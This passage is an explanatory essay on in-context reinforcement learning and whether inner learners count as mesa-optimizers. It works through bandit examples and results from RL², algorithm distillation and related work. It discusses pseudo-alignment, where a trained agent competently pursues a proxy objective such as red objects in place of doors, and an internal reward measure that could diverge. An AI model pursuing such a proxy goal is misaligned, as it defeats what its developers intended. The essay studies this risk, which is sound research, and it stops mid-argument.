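# In-context reinforcement learning as a case of learned optimization

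## Learning in the weights and learning in the context

In-context reinforcement learning is improvement at a task by trial, error and reward in a model whose weights do not change. The weights of a neural network are the numbers that training adjusts, and most machine learning improves a model by adjusting them further. Some trained networks can instead improve at a new task by using a running record of their own actions and the rewards that followed, making better choices as the record grows. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) call that record the context in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They credit *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) with coining the name of the field, but date the behaviour itself to two papers from 2016.

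In-context reinforcement learning matters to AI safety because of the worry that training, itself a search for good models, could find a model that also searches, with an objective of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what would happen in that case in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They had no confirmed example, and the closest existing research they could find was on networks that learn from reward with their weights fixed.

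Reinforcement learning is learning from a numerical score, the reward, instead of from worked answers. A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of taking each possible action $a$ in situation $s$. The return is the sum of rewards over a stretch of interaction, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. The standard mathematical description of a task is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a function that determines the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A bandit is a Markov decision process with a single state. The player chooses among levers that each pay out with their own probability, and pulling one changes nothing except what the player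 has seen.

The running example is a bandit problem with two levers, A and B. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2; otherwise the reward is 0. A fair coin flip at the start of each task determines which lever is better, and the player then gets several pulls.

### Two loops

An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm takes in data and outputs a policy. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) write this algorithm as a function $f$ and describe meta-reinforcement learning as the attempt to learn $f$ instead of designing it by hand. This involves two nested processes. The outer loop is training, which changes the weights across many tasks. In the inner loop, the resulting network adapts within one task.

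The meaning of "inner loop" varies slightly between papers. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, covers methods whose inner loop also updates parameters, though not the ones the outer loop tunes. In what follows, the inner loop always means adaptation in a network's activations (the temporary values it computes as it processes an input) or context, with every weight fixed. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), one of the two founding papers, makes the same distinction by calling learning in the weights "slow" and learning in the activations "fast".

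The outer loop's score explains why it should produce a learner at all. Beck and colleagues give the objective for weights $\theta$ as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sum_{\tau \in D_{K:H}} G(\tau)\,\Big|\, f_\theta, M\Big]\Big].$$

The network plays a drawn task $M$ for $H$ episodes, which are recorded in $D$. The objective is the sum of the returns from episode $K$ onwards, averaged over tasks. If $K$ is above zero, the network can practice before its returns count. In the lever example, each pull is an episode and all of them count.

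A policy that ignores its past pulls and rewards averages 0.5 per pull, however long it is trained, because any lever it favours is the good one in only half of all tasks. The good lever changes from task to task, so the weights can store only what stays the same, namely that one lever gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and how a win or a loss is evidence about which is which. To average more than 0.5, a policy must use earlier rewards to choose later pulls. The outer loop therefore selects for learning within a task, because the score covers the whole task and the task keeps changing.

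### How a fixed network can change its mind

It can still sound paradoxical that a frozen thing learns. What dissolves the paradox is that the weights fix a rule for updating a memory, and the memory is free to vary. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, write a network with memory as

$$(\pi_t, m_t) = f(a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}, m_{t-1}),$$

where $a$ is the last action, $o$ the last observation (including any reward), $m$ the memory state and $\pi$ the policy for the next step. The function $f$ never changes after training. Its output does, because $m$ does.

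Ortega and colleagues' simplest illustration is a predictor for a coin of unknown bias. It needs only two counters, one for heads and one for tails. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, it gives heads a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one head and 3/4 after two heads. The formula stays fixed, and only the counters change. The order of the tosses doesn't matter, because a head followed by a tail leaves the same counts as a tail followed by a head. Ortega and colleagues call this kind of memory a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that keeps everything from the past that is relevant to the next prediction. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) make the general point that a network with fixed weights and a fixed starting memory is a state machine, which one can regard as a learning algorithm.

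A recurrent network carries $m$ forward from step to step. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, does not need to, because it can reprocess the whole record at every step and recompute the counters. Moeini and colleagues write its policy as $\pi_\theta(a|s, C)$, where $\theta$ stays fixed while the context $C$ grows. The two designs are equivalent for the present purpose. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) treats both as adapting through activations alone.

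Duan and colleagues kept the memory across episodes of the same task so that evidence could accumulate. They wiped it between tasks because evidence about an old task is worthless in a new one.

### Working the levers

Before any pull, the probability that A is the good lever is 0.5. Suppose the player pulls A and wins. A win was 0.8 likely if A is good and 0.2 likely if it is not, so Bayes' rule gives

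$$P(\text{A good} \mid \text{win on A}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8.$$

A second win on A raises the probability that A is good to $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or about 0.94. Each win on A or loss on B multiplies the odds that A is good by four, and each loss on A or win on B divides them by four. One whole number $d$ therefore summarizes the history. It is the number of results favouring A minus the number favouring B, and the odds that A is good are $4^d$ to 1. The best policy pulls A when $d$ is positive, B when $d$ is negative, and either when $d$ is zero.

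If $q$ is the probability that the chosen lever is the good one, the expected reward of the pull is $0.8q + 0.2(1-q)$. A player who always pulls the lever that currently looks better therefore has the following expected rewards.

| Pull | Where the evidence stands beforehand | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No evidence, $q = 0.5$ | 0.50 |
| 2 | One sign for the favoured lever, $q = 0.8$ | 0.68 |
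| 3 | Two signs ahead ($q \approx 0.94$) with probability 0.68, level ($q = 0.5$) with probability 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 4 | Three signs ahead ($q \approx 0.98$) with probability 0.52, one ahead ($q = 0.8$) with probability 0.48 | 0.74 |

The average does not rise between the second pull and the third because a second piece of evidence never points to a better choice than the first did. It either confirms the lever that the player already favoured, which leaves the choice unchanged, or cancels the first piece and leaves the levers tied. A third piece can break a tie, so the average rises again on the fourth pull. The policy's weights stay fixed over the four pulls, and it collects about 2.6 on average, compared with 2.0 for a policy that ignores the record and 3.2 for one that knew the better lever from the start.

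Always taking the better-looking lever is the best possible policy here. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces the proof for the case where the two probabilities sum to one to Bradt and colleagues in 1956. Intuitively, both levers are then equally informative, so there is never a reason to pull the worse-looking one just to learn something. *A Confirmation of a Conjecture on the Feldman's Two-armed Bandit Problem* (2022) extends what is known about this greedy rule for two levers, but warns that it is not optimal in general. Most bandits involve a tension between exploration, pulling a lever for what it reveals, and exploitation, pulling it for what it pays. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, designed one with eleven levers and five pulls. One lever pays only 0.55 on average, but the size of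 its payout reveals which of the other ten pays 5. The first pull of any other lever is worth 1.4 on average. A greedy player therefore never starts with the informative lever, even though giving up 0.85 on the first pull secures 5 on each of the remaining four.

The two-lever policy needs the reward in the record to compute $d$. Without it, the expected reward drops back to 0.5. Wang and colleagues ran this control on very similar bandits, with pairs of probabilities such as 0.75 and 0.25. When they withheld the reward input, performance was at chance even on the easiest pair, 0.9 and 0.1.

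In the lever example, the outer loop has prepared the network for both possible tasks, and the inner loop only identifies which one it is in. This is called task location, and a sceptic might say that it does not really count as learning. How far it also describes larger systems is an empirical question that the arithmetic above cannot settle.

### Optimizers produced by optimizers

So training can produce a fixed network that runs a learning procedure, an inner learner. Whether an inner learner is what Hubinger and colleagues were worried about depends on their definitions, which are stricter than the everyday meanings of the words.

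*Risks from Learned Optimization* defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, strategies or similar for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, and behaviour alone does not establish it.

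The training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. The base objective is the criterion by which it selects among models, which in reinforcement learning is generally expected return. If the trained model is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer (*mesa* is offered as the opposite of *meta*, below instead of above), and the criterion it uses to select among its own options is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good scores during training, and nobody specifies it directly.

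"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is what an outside observer would infer from what the system does. Formally, the behavioural objective is the result of perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that would explain a system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, the useless one of behaving like a bottle cap, but only an optimizer has a mesa-objective. Inner alignment is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective, while outer alignment is agreement between the base objective and what the programmers wanted.

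A toy case from the same paper shows how inner alignment can fail. An agent trains on mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in training happen to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores, and the training signal favours neither. The trained agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It may go to the blue door, which Hubinger and colleagues would count as robust alignment if the agent's objective agrees with the intended one generally. It may instead go competently to the red objects, which they call pseudo-alignment, or it may fail to navigate the maze competently at all. A pseudo-aligned agent keeps its skill at getting through mazes in the new setting but doesn't pursue the intended objective.

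The lever task can easily be given the same ambiguity. Suppose that a green lamp had come on with every win in training, and that the network's input included the lamp as well as the reward. A network that counts rewards and a network that counts lamps would pull the same levers and score the same until they met a task in which the lamp lit up on losses. The levers also show why the definition of an optimizer will be awkward to apply, because two networks could make exactly the same pulls by different methods. One might compute the expected reward of each lever and choose the higher, which is a kind of search over two options. The other might only have a rule that maps the sign of $d$ to a lever, which looks more like a bottle cap.

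The maze and lever examples also differ in how much is settled during training. The maze agent's objective, whether doors or redness, was fixed in training and stays the same in every maze. An inner learner starts each new task without much of what will guide its behaviour, and gets it from the context. Hubinger and colleagues hold that a mesa-optimizer's objective depends entirely on its internal workings, but in a network with memory those workings include activations that change with every reward.

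This leaves three questions about in-context reinforcement learning. Is the inner learner an optimizer, or only a well-selected rule that behaves like one? If it is an optimizer, is its objective the one scored in training, the one implied by the rewards in its context, or something that merely correlated with both? Can a goal form in such a system during use, while its weights stay fixed?

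## How training produces a learner inside a network

Several different kinds of training produce inner learners. In meta-reinforcement learning, the outer loop rewards a network for doing well over a whole task. Other methods use no reward in the outer loop and train the network only to predict the actions in a dataset. The training method determines the base objective and affects what kind of learner develops.

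### Reward over a whole task

RL², the method of Duan and colleagues, uses a recurrent network that at every step receives the current state, the last action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm produces an inner learner by adjusting the network's weights to raise the total discounted reward over all the episodes on one task.

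Duan and colleagues tested it on bandits whose levers had win probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, against methods that people had designed for this problem. The Gittins index gives each lever a score and picks the highest, which is the best possible policy when play goes on forever with discounted rewards. UCB1 adds a bonus to levers that it has seldom tried. Thompson sampling draws one guess about the levers from its current beliefs and acts as if the guess were true. These are the average total rewards over 1,000 problems in three of the nine settings:

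| Levers | Pulls | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² performs about as well as the Gittins index on all but the largest problem, where it does much worse. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, and it then matched the method's performance. So the network could implement a better procedure, but the outer loop had not produced it.

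The pattern was similar on randomly generated decision processes with ten states and five actions. With ten episodes per task, RL² earned 156.2 and the best hand-designed method 150.2. With a hundred episodes, RL² earned 1,913.7 and the best alternative 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues think RL² leads at ten episodes because it stops exploring sooner. Ten episodes are too few to estimate the 140 unknown quantities in such a task, and the outer loop had trained the network to perform well with that few.

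They also trained a network to find a target in small mazes from images, with two episodes per maze. Successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In the third, fourth and fifth episodes, which were not part of training, the average rose to about 43. The network occasionally lost track of the target's location and searched the maze again.

Wang and colleagues, working at the same time, focused more on tasks with a shared structure. They trained some networks on pairs of levers whose probabilities sum to one, as in the running example, and others on independent levers. On linked pairs, the first group did about as well as the Gittins index and better than the second group, but it did worse on independent levers. This kind of training therefore produces an algorithm with a built-in assumption about which tasks it will face, rather than a general-purpose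 bandit algorithm.

Training does not always produce a learner. In a task adapted from a 1949 experiment with monkeys, each episode paired two images, one of which always gave a reward of 1 and the other −1. Successful networks chose the rewarded image from the second trial onwards, even with images they had never seen in training. But only 43% of training runs reached that level with the best settings, and only 26% with a simpler architecture.

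Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed that the brain learns in the same two loops, with dopamine driving slow changes in the connections of the prefrontal cortex and that region's activity doing the fast learning. In one of their simulations, the win probabilities held steady for a while and then fluctuated. With its weights fixed, the network learned faster in the volatile periods, as people do. Its effective learning rate was orders of magnitude larger than the outer loop's rate of 0.00005. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an experiment that gives the split some biological support. Learning across sessions depended on changes to synapses in one part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session depended on that region's ongoing activity.

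### The two-step task

Wang and colleagues had also asked whether the inner algorithm could differ from the outer one in kind, not just in its learning rate. Their outer algorithm was model-free, meaning it made rewarded actions more likely without representing what each action leads to. A model-based algorithm represents these consequences and uses them to look ahead.

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to distinguish model-free from model-based reinforcement learning. The player chooses between two actions. Action 1 leads to state X with probability 0.75 and to state Y with probability 0.25, and action 2 does the reverse. One state then gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. Which state is better changes from episode to episode, but the transition probabilities stay the same.

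Suppose the player takes action 1, lands in Y by the unlikely route, and wins. A model-free learner tends to repeat action 1, because reward followed it. A model-based learner infers that Y is the better state with probability 0.9 and that action 2 is the usual way there. Action 2 then has an expected reward of 0.66, compared with 0.34 for action 1, so the model-based learner switches to action 2. The trained network behaved like the model-based learner, although a model-free algorithm had trained it.

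Wang and colleagues suspected that their network made these choices without planning, as a model-free system can if it has a suitable representation of the task. Because the transition probabilities never changed in training, a fixed rule is enough: a win in X or a loss in Y counts towards action 1, and a win in Y or a loss in X counts towards action 2. Following this rule requires only a tally, like the number $d$ in the lever example, and no looking ahead. Tasks in which the transitions also vary would be a harder test. Wang and colleagues point to earlier work on random mazes, in which recurrent networks came to approximate dynamic programming, a method that computes the value of each position from the values of the positions it leads to.

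### Copying a learning algorithm

When Duan and colleagues trained their network on the Gittins method's choices, they were already using a second route, which replaces reward in the outer loop with imitation. Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind developed this into algorithm distillation in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. They first ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, the source, separately on each of many tasks, and saved everything it did from its first clumsy episode to its last competent one. They then trained a transformer to predict the source's next action from the record so far, by minimizing

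$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \,\big|\, h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big).$$

Here $n$ runs over the tasks and $t$ over the steps, $h$ is the history of observations, actions and rewards, $o$ is the current observation, and $a$ is the action the source took. The loss is low when the transformer gives high probability to the recorded actions.

This loss has no term for reward, so the transformer learns to improve from the data, in which the source's policy gets better over each history. To predict the next action well, the transformer has to infer from the context how good the policy has become and what a slightly better one would do. When it then acts in a new task and fills its context with its own results, the same kind of prediction improves its performance.

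The simplest navigation test is Dark Room, a grid of nine by nine cells with an invisible goal. The agent starts in the centre, sees only its own coordinates, and can step in four directions or stay put. An episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent learns where the goal is only by reaching it and receiving a reward of 1. A harder version uses a 17 by 17 grid and gives the reward only once per episode. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which makes 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer learned from 2,000 histories in these environments, and then started each test task with an empty context.

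The transformer improved over successive episodes in all of them, and by the end it matched an RL² network trained for a billion steps. In a three-dimensional maze with image input, it came within 13% of RL². The transformer has to find the goal by trial and error because it has no other source of information about it, although finding one cell among 81 could be seen as closer to looking something up than to learning.

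The most informative comparison is with expert distillation, in which Laskin and colleagues kept the same architecture and long context but trained only on the behaviour of a finished expert. In Dark Room, the resulting model did not improve and sometimes got worse. An expert walks straight to the goal, so its records contain no searching for the model to imitate when the goal's location is unknown. When Laskin and colleagues filled the context with episodes from a half-trained agent, the expert-trained model roughly maintained that level of play, while the model trained on learning histories kept improving until it was close to optimal.

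Two further experiments varied the context length and the number of training tasks. Learning first appeared when the context covered about one episode, but near-optimal learning required two to four. In Dark Key-to-Door, models trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not learn new tasks. Models trained on 37 to 151 tasks learned a little, and those trained on 1,212 and 2,424 tasks learned best.

Laskin and colleagues also claim that the distilled learner is more data-efficient than its source, meaning that it needs less experience to reach a given level. This is true of their results, but it is less surprising given how they produced the training histories. In the grid tasks, the source ran 100 copies in parallel and pooled their experience, so each copy's history shows faster progress than its own experience could have produced. The transformer learned from these individual histories. In a second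 test, the source had a single copy, and Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode, which turned 2,000 episodes of slow progress into 200 episodes of fast progress. The transformer learned to improve at this faster rate, which is a useful finding, but the speed came from how they prepared the records. The source also reached slightly higher final performance than the transformer.

Training by imitation and by reward left different assumptions in the learner. In a bandit with ten levers, odd-numbered levers were the rewarding ones 95% of the time in training, and even-numbered levers were 95% of the time at test. RL², which was trained by reward, learned well on tasks like those in training but failed after the reversal. Algorithm distillation, which uses imitation, did nearly as well as its source, a method related to UCB1 that treats all levers alike at the start. Plausibly, reward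 training favored building the bias towards odd levers into RL²'s weights, while algorithm distillation trained its transformer to copy an algorithm without that bias.

### Predicting the best action, or its value

A third route also trains a transformer by prediction, but the decision-pretrained transformer of Lee and colleagues (2023) learns to predict the optimal action for each task, whatever action the recorded agent took. In the lever example, a record might contain one win on A, and the label would be whichever lever is better. Since A is better in 80% of the tasks that produce this record, the prediction with the lowest average loss gives A a probability of 0.8. This method needs no record of a learning algorithm, but someone has to know the best action in every training task.

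Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Data to Strong Policy*, try to do without both good labels and good behaviour. Their transformer predicts the value of each action, written $Q$, which is the total reward to expect from taking the action and then acting as well as possible. The training target for a recorded step is

$$y_t = r_t + \max_{a'} \hat{Q}_{t+1}(x_{t+1}, a'),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward received, $x_{t+1}$ is the context after the step, and $\hat{Q}$ is the network's own current estimate. The target thus combines an observed reward with a prediction about the rest of the task. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the network takes the action with the highest estimated value and adds the result to its context.

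The lever example shows why predicting values helps with weak data. Suppose all the training records come from a player who pulls at random. A network that predicts this player's next pull learns to give each lever a probability of 0.5, whatever the record contains. A network that predicts values from the same records learns that, after one win on A, a final pull of A pays 0.68 on average and a final pull of B pays 0.32. It therefore picks A, and does better than the player whose records it was trained on.

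Lin and colleagues report large gains over behaviour prediction on random data. Their theoretical guarantee depends on how well the data cover the situations and actions that matter, and doesn't require the recorded actions to have earned much reward. Coverage is the weak point because no reward corrects the network's estimate for an action that never appears in a given context, and taking the maximum in the target favours estimates that are too high. They prove that a transformer can represent the required values, but not that training will find them.

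Two tasks can look identical and reward opposite actions, as the two lever tasks do. Including both in a training batch teaches the network how to use evidence, but each context should contain records from only one of them. If the records were mixed, nothing would show which task the player is in.

### Several attempts for a language model

The phrase "in-context learning" covers two abilities in language models. One is learning from worked examples that someone supplied, by continuing their pattern. The other is learning by trial and error from the model's own behaviour. Laskin and colleagues call this incremental in-context learning, and in 2022 they described it as much less common.

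Meta-reinforcement learning extends easily to language-model agents, which act by issuing commands to software. Each attempt at a task is an episode, the transcript of earlier attempts is the memory, and the outer loop scores the whole series of attempts. Besides actions and rewards, the memory can include the agent's notes on why it thinks an attempt failed, which it can read before the next one.

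Scoring the whole series of attempts matters because it can reward exploration. In Wang and colleagues' eleven-lever bandit, the best policy over five pulls starts with the informative lever, but an agent trained on single pulls should never touch it. A language agent faces the same trade-off if it can use its first attempt to learn how an unfamiliar program behaves. Training that scores each attempt separately penalizes that first attempt for failing, even when it makes all the later ones succeed.

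### Why training favours an inner learner

Wang and colleagues name three ingredients: a recurrent network trained by a reinforcement-learning algorithm, a training set made up of a series of related tasks, and network input that includes the last action and the reward that followed. In their 2018 paper, they call a closely related set of conditions sufficient. "Sufficient" here can only mean that the conditions make an inner learner possible and useful, since many training runs fell short on the image task. The three ingredients are not all necessary either, because algorithm distillation works with a transformer and has no reward in its outer loop.

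Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), an essay from an AI safety company, gives a looser list with four ingredients:

- observations that correlate with reward
- observations that correlate with the agent's past actions
- a memory that persists through time
- a distribution of tasks

The reward does not have to be an input here, because an agent that sees itself getting closer to a door has the information it needs. The bandit is unusual because the player sees only the payout, which is why the performance of Wang and colleagues' networks fell to chance without it.

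Conjecture argues that these are the default conditions in reinforcement learning, so inner learners should be the norm. Most environments show the agent where it is and what its actions did. Capable agents need memory, and even an agent without memory can use marks it leaves in the environment. Conjecture also argues that even a single maze is a distribution of tasks if the agent starts from a random position, begins with a random memory state, or chooses its actions partly at random. It concedes that this argument is "somewhat pedantic".

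The argument doesn't establish its conclusion, because an agent that can see its position in a familiar maze doesn't need to learn, even if it starts in a random place. The weights can store one fixed rule that maps positions to actions. An inner learner is useful only when tasks differ in a way that the current observation doesn't reveal, so that the agent has to gather evidence. Laskin and colleagues chose environments with this property, and even then found no learning on new tasks after training on 18 tasks or fewer. Their outer loop was imitation, so the threshold may differ under reinforcement learning. Still, the result suggests that "a distribution of tasks" has to mean many tasks with something hidden. Conjecture's claim is more plausible for agents in varied and partly hidden environments than for almost every agent.

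Where something is hidden, there is a reason for the learning to happen in the activations even though the outer loop can change the weights. The outer loop can learn from an action only after the network has taken it. If the right action depends on working something out from the record, the network has to do that itself before any weight update.

This answer is incomplete, because a designer could update the weights after every step. The outer loop could then use the latest reward before the next action, just as the activations do. But gradient steps are a poor way to keep a running count. In the lever task, each result should change $d$ by exactly one. A network can do this in its activations with one addition, and start again from zero in the next task. A gradient step moves the weights a small distance in whatever direction reduces the current error, which need not correspond to adding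 one to $d$. With a learning rate like 0.00005, a single win would hardly change the next pull, and with a much larger one, the update could damage what the weights store about the other tasks.

A more speculative explanation is that when outer-loop rewards are rare, a network with its own internal measure of progress could get feedback sooner. This would matter a good deal for alignment, since such a measure could diverge from the reward. The experimental results above can be explained without assuming that networks have one.

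The best policy in a task with hidden facts depends on past observations, just as the best move in Pong depends on where the ball is. Anyone who works out the best policy for a bandit will predict that a well-trained network explores first and then settles on a lever. This reasoning makes inner learners unsurprising, but it doesn't show how complex their internal mechanisms are.

### What the training aims at

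Ortega and colleagues explain how a network can learn to act on the right probabilities without anyone programming them in. For example, suppose the first pull is on lever A in each of 1,000 tasks. In the 500 tasks where A is the good lever, that pull wins about 400 times, and in the other 500 it wins about 100 times. Of the roughly 500 records that begin with a win, A is the good lever in about 400, or 80%, which is the probability Bayes' rule gives. Drawing and playing tasks produces data whose frequencies already follow Bayes' rule, so the network only has to fit the data.

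This is amortized inference. The work of calculating the probabilities is done once, during training, and the trained network then produces the result with little computation, without necessarily carrying out the calculation. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) credits Ortega and colleagues with showing this for prediction and notes that the argument extends to decisions. The argument assumes that the network's tasks belong to the class it was trained on.

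Conjecture writes the version for decisions, which it attributes to Ortega and colleagues, as

$$P(a_t \mid h_t) = \int_\psi P(a_t \mid \psi, h_t)\, P(\psi \mid h_t)\, d\psi.$$

In the lever example only two tasks are possible, so the integral is a sum of two terms.

| Term | Meaning | Value after one win on A |
|---|---|---|
| $h_t$ | The record of actions and observations so far | Pulled A, won |
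| $\psi$ | The hidden facts that define the task | Either "A is good" or "B is good" |
| $P(\psi \mid h_t)$ | How likely each task is, given the record | 0.8 for "A is good", 0.2 for "B is good" |
| $P(a_t \mid \psi, h_t)$ | How likely the action is to be the best one if the task were known | For pulling A: 1 if A is good, 0 if B is good |
| $P(a_t \mid h_t)$ | The result | For pulling A: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8 |

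The result is the probability that A is the best lever, which is what a network learns when its training labels are optimal actions. Choosing levers with these probabilities is called Thompson sampling, and it does not collect the most reward. A player who pulled A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2 would choose the good lever 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time and earn about 0.61 on the pull, while always pulling A earns 0.68. Ortega and colleagues treat Thompson sampling agents and Bayes-optimal agents as separate constructions.

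The gap is wider in the bandit with eleven levers. If the player knew the task, the informative lever would never be the best one to pull, so $P(a_t \mid \psi, h_t)$ is zero for that lever in every possible task, and the integral is zero too. Yet the best policy starts with it, and so did Wang and colleagues' trained network. For training on return, as in RL², the better description is that the network approximates

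$$\arg\max_a \sum_\psi P(\psi \mid h_t)\, Q(a; \psi, h_t),$$

where $Q$ is now the expected reward over the rest of the task if the hidden facts are $\psi$ and the player takes action $a$ and then continues as well as its growing record allows. This gives credit for information, because a better record improves the later choices. On the last pull of the lever example it compares 0.68 with 0.32 and picks A.

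The correction doesn't affect Conjecture's main use of the formula, because both versions average over possible worlds. Conjecture suggests that a large network might approximate the average by sampling a few likely worlds, considering the consequences of different actions in each, and choosing the action that does best across them. These steps resemble planning, and Conjecture describes this as its most convincing reason to expect larger inner learners to plan. It also acknowledges that a network might instead learn heuristics that approximate the whole expression without computing its parts. Such a heuristic exists for the two levers, because a network can always choose the right pull from the sign of $d$ without representing either world.

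## Whether an inner learner counts as an optimizer

The argument that an inner learner is a mesa-optimizer is short enough to set out in full.

1. The trained network gets better at new tasks while its weights stay fixed.
2. So it runs a learning algorithm.
3. Learning algorithms are optimizers.
4. So the network is an optimizer that training produced, in other words a mesa-optimizer.

Premises 1 and 2 are true on a modest reading, but premise 3 is a problem. It covers a network that just counts wins only if "optimizer" is defined broadly. *Risks from Learned Optimization* defines the term more narrowly, as a model that searches through options and scores them against an objective represented inside it.

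### Getting better with fixed weights

A player can improve at the levers with a very simple rule called win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats the last pull after a win and switches levers after a loss. The good lever wins with probability 0.8 and the bad lever loses with probability 0.8, so whichever lever the player pulls, the next pull is on the good one with probability 0.8. The expected reward therefore rises from 0.50 on the first pull to 0.68 on the second and stays there. Over four pulls, this player collects 2.54 on average, while the best policy collects 2.60. The difference becomes clear only in a longer task, where a player who keeps the tally $d$ approaches 0.8 per pull and one who uses win-stay, lose-shift stays at 0.68.

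A rise in performance after the first pull shows only that a network uses its latest reward. Performance has to keep improving over later pulls to show that the network accumulates evidence.

The tasks in some experiments are also less "new" than the word suggests. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) used environments with only two tasks each, and both tasks appeared in training and in testing. It compared an ordinary RL² network with one called RL¹, whose memory was wiped after every episode but which was told its task from the second episode onwards. RL¹ therefore could not learn from one episode to the next.

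The two networks performed alike. In a bandit where one lever always gave a reward of 1 and the other gave none, both networks pulled at random once and then chose correctly, earning an average reward of 9.5 out of 10. In a corridor with a goal at one end or the other, both searched in the first episode and walked straight to the goal in the second. Alver and Precup conclude that RL²'s memory acts as a belief state, a probability distribution over the tasks the agent might be facing.

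That is a plausible reading, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Any network that plays these tasks perfectly will match RL¹, whatever its memory contains. And because a single pull reveals the task, the experiment can't distinguish a graded belief from a simple switch. The comparison does show that knowing the current task is enough to explain the improvement.

### A learning algorithm, or a good model

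Something in the network turns a record of results into better choices. It can be called a learning algorithm or, equally correctly, a policy that depends on what it has observed. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses both ideas when it describes a fully trained RL² network as a free-standing learning algorithm that mimics the Bayes-optimal policy.

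A weather predictor shows how gradually a model of the data comes to look like a learner. Suppose that rain always comes in spells of exactly two days. After the first wet day the predictor forecasts another, and nobody would say that it had learned to do so from that day. Now suppose the spells vary in length, so that a wet day only makes another more likely. The predictor gets better at forecasting rain after one example, which starts to look like learning. If each further wet day raises the chance of the next, its forecasts keep changing with experience, like those of the coin predictor that Ortega and colleagues described. Finally, suppose the pattern itself changes over time, from strict alternation to independent days to a cycle of two wet days and one dry. To handle all this, the predictor has to infer the current pattern from recent days, and by then it looks much like a general-purpose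 learner. It reached that point by becoming a good model of more varied weather, without anyone adding a second algorithm.

Task location is at the less general end of this scale. A network that locates tasks can identify situations its training covered, while a more general learner can pick up regularities its training did not cover. It seems right to distinguish the two, even though the difference is one of degree.

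The available evidence suggests that RL² is closer to locating a task from its training than to learning a new one. Alver and Precup list failures that other groups reported. An RL² agent trained to make a simulated ant robot run forwards could not make it run backwards. Another agent did poorly on Meta-World, a robotics benchmark whose test tasks were absent from its training. Both failures are expected, in their view, because the network cannot form an accurate belief about a task it never trained on.

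Wang and colleagues found a result that looks more like general learning. Networks trained only on easier pairs of linked levers did about as well on the hardest pairs as networks trained on those, or slightly better. The tally explains how this could happen without much generality. When two levers' probabilities sum to one, following the sign of $d$ is the best policy whatever they are, so a network that found this rule on easy pairs already has the right rule for hard ones. Training on the hardest pairs transferred relatively poorly to the others, so evidently not every network found exactly this rule.

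### When learning is a search

Hubinger and colleagues nearly assert premise 3. They count training algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible weights. Whether an inner learner counts as one depends on whether the same reason applies to it.

It doesn't apply to the tally. After a win on A, $d$ goes up by one. The network evaluates no other values of $d$ and has no score for comparing them. Choosing a lever from the sign of $d$ need not involve comparing options either.

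A learner that updates value estimates is a harder case. Suppose it keeps an estimate $V$ of what each lever pays and, after pulling a lever and receiving reward $r$, changes that lever's estimate by

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V).$$

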